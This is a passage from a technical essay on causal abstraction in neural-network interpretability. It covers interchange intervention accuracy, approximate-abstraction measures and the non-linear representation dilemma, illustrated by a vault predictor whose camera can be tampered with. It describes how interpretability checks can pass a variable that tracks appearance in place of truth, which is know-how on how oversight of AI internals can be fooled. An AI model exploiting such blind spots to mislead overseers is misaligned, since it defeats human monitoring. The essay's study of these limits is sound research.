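However, the model doesn't follow the order of events in the story. Bob would form a belief while watching Carla, but the model retrieves the answer after reading the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is efficient for a model that reads a story without knowing what it will be asked. There may be no activation for Bob's belief until the model reads a question about it. A vault predictor might similarly store the relevant facts without computing d unless its forecast depends on d. The high-level model that succeeded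 here described the inference, using labels and pointers that don't exist in the story.

The evidence comes from simple stories about which the model already answered questions correctly. In these stories, a character who misses an event is ignorant of it, whereas the vault's viewer is deceived. Prakash and colleagues also studied Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, another collection of stories.

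### Must a good predictor model the world's causes?

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Their theorem covers tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, including prediction.

The footprint example shows why such a result is plausible. If footprints and thefts always occur together, the data don't reveal which causes the other. If we tell the predictor that someone has painted a footprint on the floor, it should stop treating the footprint as evidence of theft. If we tell it that someone has staged a theft, it should predict a footprint. To get both cases right, it needs the information that thefts cause footprints.

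The theorem covers changes that fix, shift or flip a variable's value regardless of the other variables, and random mixtures of such changes. It applies to agents that know which change has occurred. If an agent's decisions are optimal after every such change, they determine the causal model of all the variables that influence its score, except in some finely tuned environments. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links. When the agent's shortfall from optimal is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

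The proof looks for mixtures at which the agent's best decision switches. For example, suppose the camera is clear and the predictor has to say whether the pedestal will look empty. Let p be the probability of a theft if nobody interferes. If we force a theft with probability q, the pedestal will be empty with probability

q + (1 − q)p.

The best answer switches to "empty" when the probability of "empty" exceeds 1/2. If the predictor switches at q = 4/9, then p, the probability of a theft, must be 0.1, so we can recover p from the predictor's answers alone.

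This supports the idea that a sufficiently robust predictor has information about the diamond, because the diamond influences the video. But the theorem doesn't show where that information is. Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy, its rule for choosing decisions, as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. An enormous table listing the best decision for every observation and every change would also satisfy the theorem, yet contain no variable for the diamond. The computation also doesn't have to run in the same direction as causation in the world. A predictor can have the information that thefts cause footprints and still compute t from F.

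The theorem also takes the environment's variables as given and requires the agent to adapt to changes in all of them. To apply it to the diamond, we would need to specify in the predictor's input that someone has removed the diamond and be sure that the predictor interprets this correctly, which is close to the problem we are trying to solve. A predictor that is accurate only on ordinary recordings needn't have learned whether thefts cause footprints or footprints cause thefts. Richens and Everitt expect agents that adapt to fewer changes to have partial causal models.

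Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue sequences of goals. From such an agent's choices, one can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here n is the largest number of goals in a sequence, and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. With P = 0.1, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045. These probabilities can't be inferred from the choices of an agent that is optimal only at reaching goals in the next step. The proof applies only if the agent observes the complete state of its environment, so it doesn't cover a diamond hidden behind a screen.

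## Approximate abstraction and what a high score can hide

One failed swap in a million is enough to rule out exact abstraction. Trained networks rarely meet that standard, as the scores for Alpaca and Llama showed, and even a predictor that represents the diamond will probably fail some swaps. The ideal gas law is also inaccurate for real gases, but people still use it to understand and control them. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses this example to argue that a theory of abstraction should measure how far a simple model is from exact. The choice of measure matters a great deal for the vault.

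### Measuring the distance from exact abstraction

To relax the abstraction condition, we pick a distance d between high-level states and measure how far apart the condition's two sides are. For an input u and a low-level intervention i, let

gap(u, i) = d(τ(Run(L on u under i)), Run(H on u under ω(i))).

The strictest measure that Beckers and colleagues define is the worst case,

max over u and i of gap(u, i).

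If it is at most α, the simple model is an α-approximate abstraction, and α = 0 gives exact abstraction again. When the inputs have probabilities, we can average over them but still take the worst intervention:

max over i of Σ_u P(u) gap(u, i).

Even this can be too strict, because people can carry out one high-level intervention in many ways. Someone could set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody does. Beckers and colleagues therefore also let the modeller state how likely each low-level intervention i is as a way of carrying out a high-level intervention j:

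max over j of Σ_u P(u) Σ_i P(i | j) gap(u, i).

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues generalise further. Their graded measure is

Stat over i drawn from P of Sim(τ(Run(L under i)), Run(H under ω(i))),

where the researcher chooses a function Sim that compares two high-level states, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a statistic such as the average or the maximum. They give the example of approximating addition by rounding both numbers down to a multiple of 10 first. Rounding 17 and 25 first gives 30, while rounding their sum gives 40. The results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens in 45% of cases, so the average error is 4.5 and the worst is 10. Interchange intervention accuracy is the case where Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the average.

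The mathematics does not determine these choices. Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave d open, since one researcher may care about errors in a person's recorded height and another may not. Suppose we measured the distance between two videos by the share of pixels that differ, and the diamond filled 0.1% of the picture. A model that was wrong about the diamond every time would then have a worst-case distance of only 0.001.

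### A score of 99% for the wrong variable

Suppose half the vault's inputs involve a theft and, independently, someone covers the camera in 1% of them. We test a site that carries the appearance, A, on the hypothesis that it carries the diamond's presence, D. In the earlier table of 16 swaps, copying A and copying D gave different videos only if the source involved a theft and exactly one of the two inputs had a covered camera. The probability of this is

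0.5 × (2 × 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.0099.

The appearance variable therefore scores about 99% as the diamond. This looks even better next to the score for an unused site, which is 50.5%. Swapping an unused site gives the wrong video when the base has a clear camera and the two inputs differ in whether there is a theft, which happens for 0.99 × 0.5 = 49.5% of pairs. The appearance variable's failures all involve tampering, the only situation where the difference between D and A matters. But a researcher who saw 99% against a floor of 50.5% would probably be pleased and put the remaining 1% down to noise.

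Other measures give very different figures for the same site. In the table, d is 1 if the videos differ and 0 if they match, and each source counts as a separate intervention.

| Average over | Worst case over | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bases and sources | 1 |
| Bases | Sources | 0.99 |
| Bases, and sources with the same D | Values of D | 0.0198 |
| Bases and sources | Nothing | 0.0099 |

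The second row is high because of one source, a theft behind a screen. Copying A from it puts a diamond in the video, while the toy vault model predicts an empty pedestal for the 99% of bases with a clear camera. In the third row, that source makes up only 1% of the ways to set D to 0, so it has little effect on the value. The last row is 1 minus the IIA.

People may not recognise a theft behind a screen. If we leave such thefts out of the sources, the worst source is a theft in plain view. It fails only for the 1% of bases with a covered camera, so the figure in the second row drops from 0.99 to 0.01. The figure in the first row stays at 1 because a theft in plain view still fails as the source when the diamond in the base is safe behind a screen.

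A worst-case measure would also be 1 for a site that carried D but failed only one swap in a million for some unrelated reason. Nobody can try every input to a large network, so in practice the worst case is the worst one found so far.

Balancing the test set seems more practical. If the camera is covered in half the inputs, all 16 pairs in the table of swaps are equally likely, so the appearance variable's score falls to 75%, while a site that carries D still scores 100%. But we can balance a test only for kinds of tampering that we know about, such as a screen, and the vault's search procedure might well find a way of fooling the camera that nobody has thought of.

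### Simplifying in stages

Reducing a large predictor to a five-variable model will probably take several intermediate models, and small errors at each stage can add up to a large one. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) show that the total error can even exceed the sum of the errors at each stage. Their example is a model of two air conditioners that affect a room's temperature. They remove the influence of one air conditioner, then that of the other, and compare the models' predictions when both machines are on their top setting. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first step has an error of 0.22 and the second 0.39, but the final model differs from the original by 1.52.

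Their own measure prevents this. For each set of high-level variables, and each way of fixing their values, they compare two distributions over all the high-level variables. The simple model predicts one. The other comes from making a matching intervention in the detailed model, chosen at random from a distribution the modeller supplies, and translating the results. The distance between the two is the square root of their Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fair coin decides which distribution to sample from, the divergence is the number of bits of information the sample gives about the coin, from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The error is the largest such distance over all sets of variables and all values. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the error of two steps together is at most the sum of their separate errors. For the air conditioners, the separate errors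 are 0.2 and 0.22, and the error of the two steps together is 0.37.

In the vault example, comparing only the distributions of videos can miss an error. Suppose we set D to 0 by copying from a random theft into a random base. The toy model predicts a diamond when the base has a screen, which is 1% of the time. If the site really carries A, a diamond appears when the source has a screen, which is also 1% of the time, so the videos alone would show no error. Rischel and Weichwald's measure reveals the error because the sets of variables it covers include D and C together. With D at 0 and C at 1, the toy model always predicts a diamond, while the swap produces one only 1% of the time, a distance of about 0.98.

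They object to distances like those of Beckers and colleagues because the modeller has to decide how important each high-level variable is just after inventing it. The objection is fair for science in general but weaker for the vault, where we know from the start that the diamond is what matters.

### Splitting the inputs

An average also does not show which inputs the failures come from. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to identify those inputs.

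1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate site for the variable, for example with DAS.
3. Link two inputs if swapping the site gives the predicted output in both directions. Then look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

When Geiger and colleagues tested BERT, they required every swap in a set to work. The third step relaxes that requirement, and the fourth step adds a rule for new inputs.

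One of their tests has the same structure as the toy vault model. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each o is a fact about whether two symbols in the input match. Here o3 corresponds to the diamond, "o1 and o2" to the screen, and the answer to the appearance. At one site, the hypothesis that the network stores the answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The researchers then split the inputs by whether "o1 and o2" was true, and found that swaps worked well within each group but badly between them. The site seems to carry only o3 (the diamond) rather than the answer (the appearance), and the two are equal whenever "o1 and o2" is false. A site that carried exactly o3 would score 1 − 0.5 × (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.81, which is close to the measured score.

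Li and colleagues then studied how the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds an item in a list of ten groups, such as people filling containers with drinks. They tested the hypothesis that the model stores the position of the group in question. Only 24% of input pairs were linked. The hypothesis held mainly for the first three groups and the last one, and failed for those in the middle. A classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder picked out inputs on which IIA was 98%.

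Their third test shows that a high score within a group can tell us little. They looked for the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B, where a subspace trained to carry only that attribute had an IIA of 14.3%. Splitting the inputs gave one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But copying the language from one English-speaking city to another shouldn't change the model's answer, so a site the model doesn't use would also score highly.

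If we apply this method to the vault with the appearance variable A as our candidate for D, it should give us the clue we need by separating clear cameras from covered ones. Within either group, copying A has the same effect as copying D. But if only 1% of inputs involve tampering, about 98.5% of all pairs are already linked, so a search with a 98% threshold could put every input in one group and report no problem. A stricter threshold or a sample with more tampering would help.

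### Using several models at once

If we know that a hypothesis holds for only some inputs, we can use different hypotheses for different inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then used DAS with 256-dimensional subspaces to test whether each layer stored the separate numbers, the sum of two of them or the total.

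Each of the three numbers could be found separately up to layer 4, but only their total could be found by layer 11. No informative model fitted the layers in between well, though one that adds the first two numbers first did better than those that use the other two partial sums. A model that stores only the total scored perfectly at every layer, because copying everything relevant from the source always reproduces the source's answer.

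Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. The intermediate variable in their combined model depends on the input, and some inputs have none. A model with no intermediate variables can't be wrong about the network's internals, but it doesn't explain them either. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both the IIA and the share of inputs that the combined model explains, and raising one tends to lower the other. On addition and on a logic task, combined models explained more inputs than single models at every level of IIA.

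This describes a messy network more accurately than a single average does. In the vault example, though, counting inputs has the same problem as the 99% score. A combined model could use D when the camera is clear and no internal variable when the camera is covered. That model would explain 99% of inputs, and every swap among them would succeed, even at a site that carries the appearance.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

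A researcher who tests a few thousand swaps has only an estimate of the IIA. The estimate can also mislead if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and gives guarantees about that average. If we fix the number of swaps n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is within

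√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true score. For 10,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is about 0.014. Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. The better versions adapt to how much the scores vary, and in the experiments they needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs.

One experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits. A simplified version kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and each test replaced the values of some of those units with their values from another image. With a 10% chance of replacing each value, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to guarantee agreement of at least 90%. With a 50% chance, they agreed only 68.9% of the time. The networks were the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of interventions. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several choices of intervention.

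The method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions where the abstraction seems likely to fail. To keep the average unbiased, each result is weighted by its intended probability divided by the probability of sampling it. In the vault, we could make tampering common in the sample and soon see how the appearance variable fails. But after weighting, its score would return to 99%, and with enough swaps we could guarantee a score of at least 98% for the wrong variable. Asiaee says clearly that the guarantees concern how well we have estimated a score, not whether the abstraction is the right one.

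### Testing the measures themselves

To find out which measures can be trusted, researchers have to test them on systems whose correct simple description is already known. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, built a benchmark of ten such systems, including a gas of interacting particles, a 1970s processor simulated transistor by transistor, and a transformer whose weights a compiler produced from a known program. For each system, they also made incorrect descriptions and tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish these from the correct one.

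Measures based on causal abstraction did best overall, but IIA detected the error in only two of six controlled experiments. The errors were subtle ones that ordinary runs would not reveal or that appear only under particular interventions. A new measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six. CAE is an average gap, like Geiger and colleagues' graded measure, but it fixes the values of randomly chosen high-level variables, often several at once. It also adds noise to the parts of the system that the simple model leaves out, to check that they have no effect. Without this check, CAE missed two of the six errors.

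CAE draws the values of high-level variables uniformly. In the vault example, it would set C to 1 as often as to 0, no matter how rare real tampering is, so it would have the same advantage as a balanced test set. This works only because the toy model has a variable for the screen.

Méloux and colleagues also measured how many interventions it takes to detect a rare error. They used a transformer that ranks the items in a list, and a description of it that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. This happens with probability 1/ℓ for a list of length ℓ, and detecting the error 95% of the time took about 2.5ℓ interventions. In general, the number of interventions needed to detect an error that affects a fraction p of inputs is proportional to 1/p, regardless of the network's size.

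For the appearance variable, it takes about 300 random pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with 11 pairs in the balanced test. Three hundred swaps take little compute, but it is harder to notice that the failures matter, because three failures in 300 would look like a good result in a real network.

### When one intervention stands for several

So far the simple model has been right about D and the site has been wrong. Another problem arises when a state map merges values that have different effects, for example if "covered" could mean either a picture of a diamond or a black cloth. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the rule against this the abstract invariance condition. Total cholesterol violates it because it adds together one type that raises the risk of heart disease and another that lowers it.

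Their main example has three insurance plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, but only 0.1 under plan 2. If an analyst merges plans 1 and 2 into "cheap", there is no single success rate for claims when we give someone a cheap plan, because the rate depends on which of the two they get.

Xia and Bareinboim keep the merged variable and treat the missing detail as a hidden random quantity. Intervening to choose "cheap" then means choosing plan 1 or plan 2 with certain probabilities, which the modeller has to set. One natural choice is how often each company sells each plan. One company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, so its cheap plans succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The other company has the opposite ratio, which gives 0.26. The simple model now needs an arrow from the company to the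 claim, although in the detailed model the company affects the claim only through the plan it sells.

The same thing happens in the vault if a site stores D and C together and we label it "diamond present", ignoring C. The states "gone, camera clear" and "gone, camera covered" both count as D = 0, but copying the first produces an empty pedestal in the video and copying the second produces a diamond. With tampering in 1% of inputs, the repaired model would give a probability of 0.01 that the video still shows a diamond after D is set to 0. This is consistent and correct on average, but it treats the effect of C as random noise, so a person could no longer use the model to ask whether someone had covered the camera.

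## Why unrestricted mappings let any network match any algorithm

Even if a candidate for the diamond variable passed every possible swap, the result would still depend on the alignment map that defined the candidate. Most of the searches described so far used rotations or other fairly simple maps. If researchers may use any invertible map, almost any accurate predictor passes, including one that doesn't use the diamond. Philosophers ran into a similar problem decades ago when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

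### Rocks that compute

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves from state to state by fixed rules. For example, a traffic light might alternate between red and green once a minute. A rock also changes from minute to minute as it warms up and its atoms move. Call its complete physical states over four minutes r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define "red" as r1 or r3 and "green" as r2 or r4, the rock goes through red, green, red and green, like the light. The same method works for any sequence of states, as long as the rock never returns to exactly the same state. John Searle made a similar point in 1992 when he argued that the molecules in the wall behind him move in some pattern that matches the structure of a word processor. Both arguments are a problem for the idea that having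 a mind is a matter of running the right program, because they imply that everything runs every program.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the rock matches the traffic light only in what actually happened, while a traffic light also has rules for what it would do in other circumstances. He also objected that Putnam's automaton has states without parts, whereas a real program's state consists of many variables. In his alternative, each state is a list of components, and a physical system implements the automaton only if it has a separate part for each component and the parts affect one another as the automaton's rules require. To implement the circuit that compares two pairs, a rock would need separate parts for S1 and S2, and changing the S1 part would have to change the output in the right way, but ordinary rocks have no such parts.

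In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as a more exact version of Chalmers's requirement. But they also allow abstraction-under-translation, which lets us rewrite the system's variables with an invertible function before looking for matching parts. Chalmers's reply depends on a rock having the wrong parts, but a sufficiently strange function can divide the rock into different parts.

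### The theorem and its assumptions

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the requirement rules out almost nothing if we allow any invertible map within each layer. Under five assumptions, every algorithm (the paper's term for a high-level model) is then an abstraction of every network that solves the same task. As in interchange interventions, we can insert only values that some input can produce.

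1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. Every output stays within reach. For each layer and each possible output, some setting of that layer's activations makes that output the network's clear first choice.
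4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct output on every input.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the assumption that no two inputs coincide holds with probability 1 for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, if the weights are random real numbers and we ignore rounding. This is not obvious, because ReLU turns all negative numbers into 0, which could give different inputs the same activations. The researchers also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The assumption about outputs can fail in a language model whose last layer has too few dimensions for its vocabulary, although in practice such models seem able to produce nearly every word.

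The last assumption is necessary because doing nothing counts as an intervention, so a network that gets ordinary inputs wrong can't match an algorithm that gets them right.

### Building a false diamond variable

A small example shows how the proof works. Number the toy vault model's four inputs as follows: 1 is a safe diamond with a clear camera, 2 is a theft in plain view, 3 is a safe diamond behind a screen, and 4 is a theft behind a screen. Suppose that a late layer of the predictor has two neurons. By this point the predictor has already settled on a video, and h1 stores it as 1 for a diamond or 0 for an empty pedestal. The other neuron, h2, stores the number of the input, but later layers ignore it. The predictor shows a diamond if h1 is above 0.5. The four inputs give these values for (h1, h2):

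(1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4).

Nothing in this layer both represents the diamond and affects the video separately from the screen. We can still find new coordinates (x, y), with x assigned to D, such that every swap of x gives the result the toy vault model predicts.

1. Map the activations for input n to (n, n). Each coordinate now identifies the input by itself, so we can read D from x. The diamond is present if x is 1 or 3.
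2. A swap takes x from the source s and y from the base b, which gives (s, b). If s and b differ, no ordinary run produces this combination, so we may choose which activations it stands for. We calculate the video that the toy vault model predicts, max(1 − T_s, C_b), and make that the value of h1. We set h2 to 10s + b so that no two swaps share the same activations.
3. Pair all the remaining activations with the remaining coordinates in any one-to-one way, so that the map is invertible everywhere.

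Suppose we copy D from a theft in plain view into a run with a safe diamond and a clear camera. The new coordinates are (2, 1), which correspond to the activations (0, 21), so the predictor shows an empty pedestal. If the base run instead has a safe diamond behind a screen, the coordinates are (2, 3), the activations are (1, 23), and the video still shows a diamond. The output is correct for all 16 pairs, so the IIA is 100%. But the map itself computes how a missing diamond changes the video and stores the result in h1, and the predictor only displays it.

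We can make the same layer match a much sillier algorithm. Let M be 1 if there is a theft or a screen but not both, and 0 otherwise. Let V = 1 − T × M, which gives the right video for all four inputs. To match this algorithm, we read M from x instead of D, and in step 2 we write in the videos that it predicts. If the source is a theft in plain view and the base is a theft behind a screen, the silly algorithm predicts an empty pedestal, while the toy vault model predicts a diamond. The layer passes both tests perfectly, using a different map for each.

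The full proof extends this construction to an infinite list of inputs and to one layer after another. Within a layer, each new coordinate assigns a different real number to every state that inputs and earlier interventions can produce. This is possible because the states can be listed, and there are more real numbers than any list can hold. Every new combination that a swap creates then needs an unused setting of the activations that leads to the required output. One is always available, because each output also has more such settings than any list can hold. The spare neuron preserves the information the next layer needs about the variables so far.

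Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem proves only that a map exists. It doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of swaps, or that a map learned on some inputs would work on others. They describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the examples at hand without capturing anything general. The table for the vault has 12 entries, one for each ordered pair of different inputs. With 1,000 inputs it would need 999,000, and a new input would have no entries until somebody worked them out.

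### Maps learned in practice

Experiments can show how far this limits a real search. Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiments on comparing two pairs of objects, using networks with three layers of 16 neurons. They compared three kinds of map: selecting whole neurons, rotating the activations, and passing the activations through a reversible neural network of adjustable size.

With rotations, IIA for the variables recording whether each pair matched fell sharply in the last layer, which suggested that the network no longer used them there. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Sutter and colleagues also tested networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The largest non-linear maps still reached an IIA of over 80% on new swaps, compared with about 50% for guessing.

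For one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object, IIA stayed at around 50% with every map tested, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The non-linear map could reach over 99% on a training set of 1,000 examples, but with 1,280,000 examples it stayed below about 55% even on the data it was trained on. It was probably too small to represent such a complicated function. In the network's last layer, the representations of the nearest inputs that agreed on both relations were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the nearest inputs that did not. The layer still encoded the identity of the first object, but in differences so small that a map would have difficulty using them. Which differences the network emphasizes therefore affects how hard a map is to learn, even if it doesn't affect whether one exists.

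Another experiment used networks that the researchers had trained to use a known algorithm. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm, And-Or, has a variable for whether the middle pair matches and another for whether either outer pair does. The other, And-Or-And, has a variable for whether the first and middle pairs both match and another for whether the middle and last pairs both match.

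Sutter and colleagues used swaps to train one network to follow And-Or-And and another to follow And-Or. With whole neurons or rotations, the scores from the second layer were about 100% for the right algorithm, while the wrong one scored around 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks. This seems the most damaging result, because the more flexible test missed a difference that the simpler test detected.

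### Language models that can't do the task

The same thing happened in language models. In indirect object identification, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from many stages of training. They used models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task.

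With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in models of every size before any training. After training, the two smallest models couldn't do the task, but the algorithm could still be matched to them, though less accurately. The results mostly held across five training runs of the largest model, but in one run the search found no match in the trained model.

The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map reached a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Simpler non-linear maps reached it only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model, where their score roughly followed the model's accuracy. Training therefore seems to have reduced how complex a map had to be, but a map could be found even without it.

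In these experiments the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training data. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, even a complex map failed in the random model. In the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and a rotation did reasonably well. The earlier match in the random model probably relied on recognising particular names, much as our false diamond variable relies on the number of each input.

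### Whether control is enough

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's arguments, but they don't think it makes causal abstraction useless. They point out that the map still lets someone control the network through the high-level variables, changing one without disturbing the others, as with the circuit that matched only after an odd recarving. On a popular philosophical account associated with James Woodward, a causal explanation is good if it gives this kind of control and answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. If we only want to explain one precisely defined behaviour, they are inclined to say that the network does implement the algorithm.

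They compare the theorem with results like Richens and Everitt's, in which an agent's successful behaviour implies that it has a certain internal structure. They also accept that some of the required interventions may be too complicated to carry out or even calculate, which would make the explanation less convincing.

The false diamond variable does give this control. If we set it to "gone", the predictor shows what the vault's camera would see without a diamond. But this helps little if the vault's owner wants to find out whether the diamond is there. To read D from x, we need a list of the inputs in which the diamond is present, and we supplied that list when we built the map. If nobody knew what happens in input 4, we couldn't find out from the map, so a reporter based on it could only give answers that people had already put in.

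Geiger and colleagues' other reply, which fits this case better, is that we usually explain behaviour to predict it in circumstances we haven't observed. They imagine a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child really works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with up and down arrows too, provided the child can tell them apart. This prediction requires the arrows to affect the same internal variable as the faces. A variable "native" to the way the child thinks would probably respond correctly to the arrows, but one assembled by an elaborate map is unlikely to.

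On this view, a match can satisfy the definition of abstraction and still be a poor explanation. The Pythia results support this, since the map for the random model failed when the names changed. It is hard, though, to say what makes a variable native before seeing how it generalises. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we can perhaps justify a preference for linear maps in this way, but they expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks.

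### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

There is some evidence that variables found by causal methods help with prediction. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether such variables could reveal when a language model's answer was wrong. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five kinds of task. They used DAS to find the variables on familiar inputs, then changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as giving prices in lira instead of dollars.

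Their best method was counterfactual simulation. For the price task, it works like this:

1. Give the model an unfamiliar question and record its answer.
2. Copy the activations for a variable, such as whether the price is above the lower bound, into several familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Use the high-level model to work out what each answer should become, and count how often the model gives that answer.

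If the swaps often fail, the model probably didn't compute the variable in its usual way, and its answer to the unfamiliar question is more likely to be wrong. The method doesn't need examples of wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues compared it with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained to predict whether the answer was right. The scores below show how often a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For methods with several versions, the table gives the best score. The probe uses the activations at the last token of the prompt.

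| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, in another currency | 96% to 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who received the object, with names from another language | 98% to 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts about cities and other things, with different examples in the prompt | 90% to 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, with distracting text | 65% to 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

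Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes tested, and improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. On familiar price questions, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91. But when the currency changed, the probe's score fell by a third, while counterfactual simulation's barely fell. Activations that predict success on familiar inputs may therefore do so because of something incidental, and knowing that the model uses a variable gives some protection against this.

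Sites with a higher IIA were generally better at predicting whether answers were right, but this stopped being true as IIA approached 100%. Some early-layer sites had a high IIA but predicted poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the variables at these sites easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They propose choosing between sites with similar IIA by checking which one predicts correctness better.

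These results support Geiger and colleagues' reply, but they don't settle which maps to allow. Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, so the experiment doesn't show that variables found with non-linear maps predict worse. In the vault example, a test like this would probably expose our false diamond variable, because it has no defined value for a fifth input. The test would be much less likely to rule out the appearance variable, A, because a predictor might well compute A and use it in unfamiliar situations too.

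### Allowing only linear maps

The most common remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This rules out the false diamond variable, because no linear map of the same two-neuron layer picks out a single coordinate for D.

A theft in plain view has activations (0, 2), and a safe diamond behind a screen has activations (1, 3). If we copy D from the safe diamond into the theft, the video should show a diamond, so the swap must raise h1 from 0 to above 0.5. With a linear map, the reverse swap changes h1 by the same amount with the opposite sign, so it would lower h1 from 1 to below 0.5 and the pedestal would look empty. But the toy vault model predicts a diamond, because the screen is still there. No linear map can satisfy both requirements, whereas the non-linear map could because it had a separate entry for each swap.

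A search restricted to linear mappings will miss the diamond's presence if the predictor stores it non-linearly, and there is some evidence that networks do store things this way. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that Róbert Csordás and others trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol has its own direction, and the length of the activation vector along that direction gives the symbol's position in the sequence. If a symbol occurs twice, both positions are encoded along the same direction, so no linear subspace holds the symbol at a particular position.

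The evidence from large language models is less clear. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a helix. But DAS can copy a whole circle, as it did for the months in Llama. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly. Apparent non-linearity can also come from choosing the wrong variable, as happened with disc colour in Othello-GPT.

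Non-linear maps scored higher than DAS in the BlackboxNLP competition, but it is hard to tell whether this is because Llama stores part of the information non-linearly or because the maps performed part of the computation attributed to Llama.

### Charging for complexity

Instead of banning non-linear maps, we could require them to justify their complexity. Suppose a rotation has an IIA of 0.90 and a non-linear map has an IIA of 0.98, and we count the rotation as 1 unit of complexity and the other map as 5. If we subtract a penalty of λ per unit, the non-linear map wins when

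0.98 − 5λ > 0.90 − λ,

which means when λ is less than 0.02. Nothing in the swap test tells us what λ should be, or how to count units of complexity in the first place.

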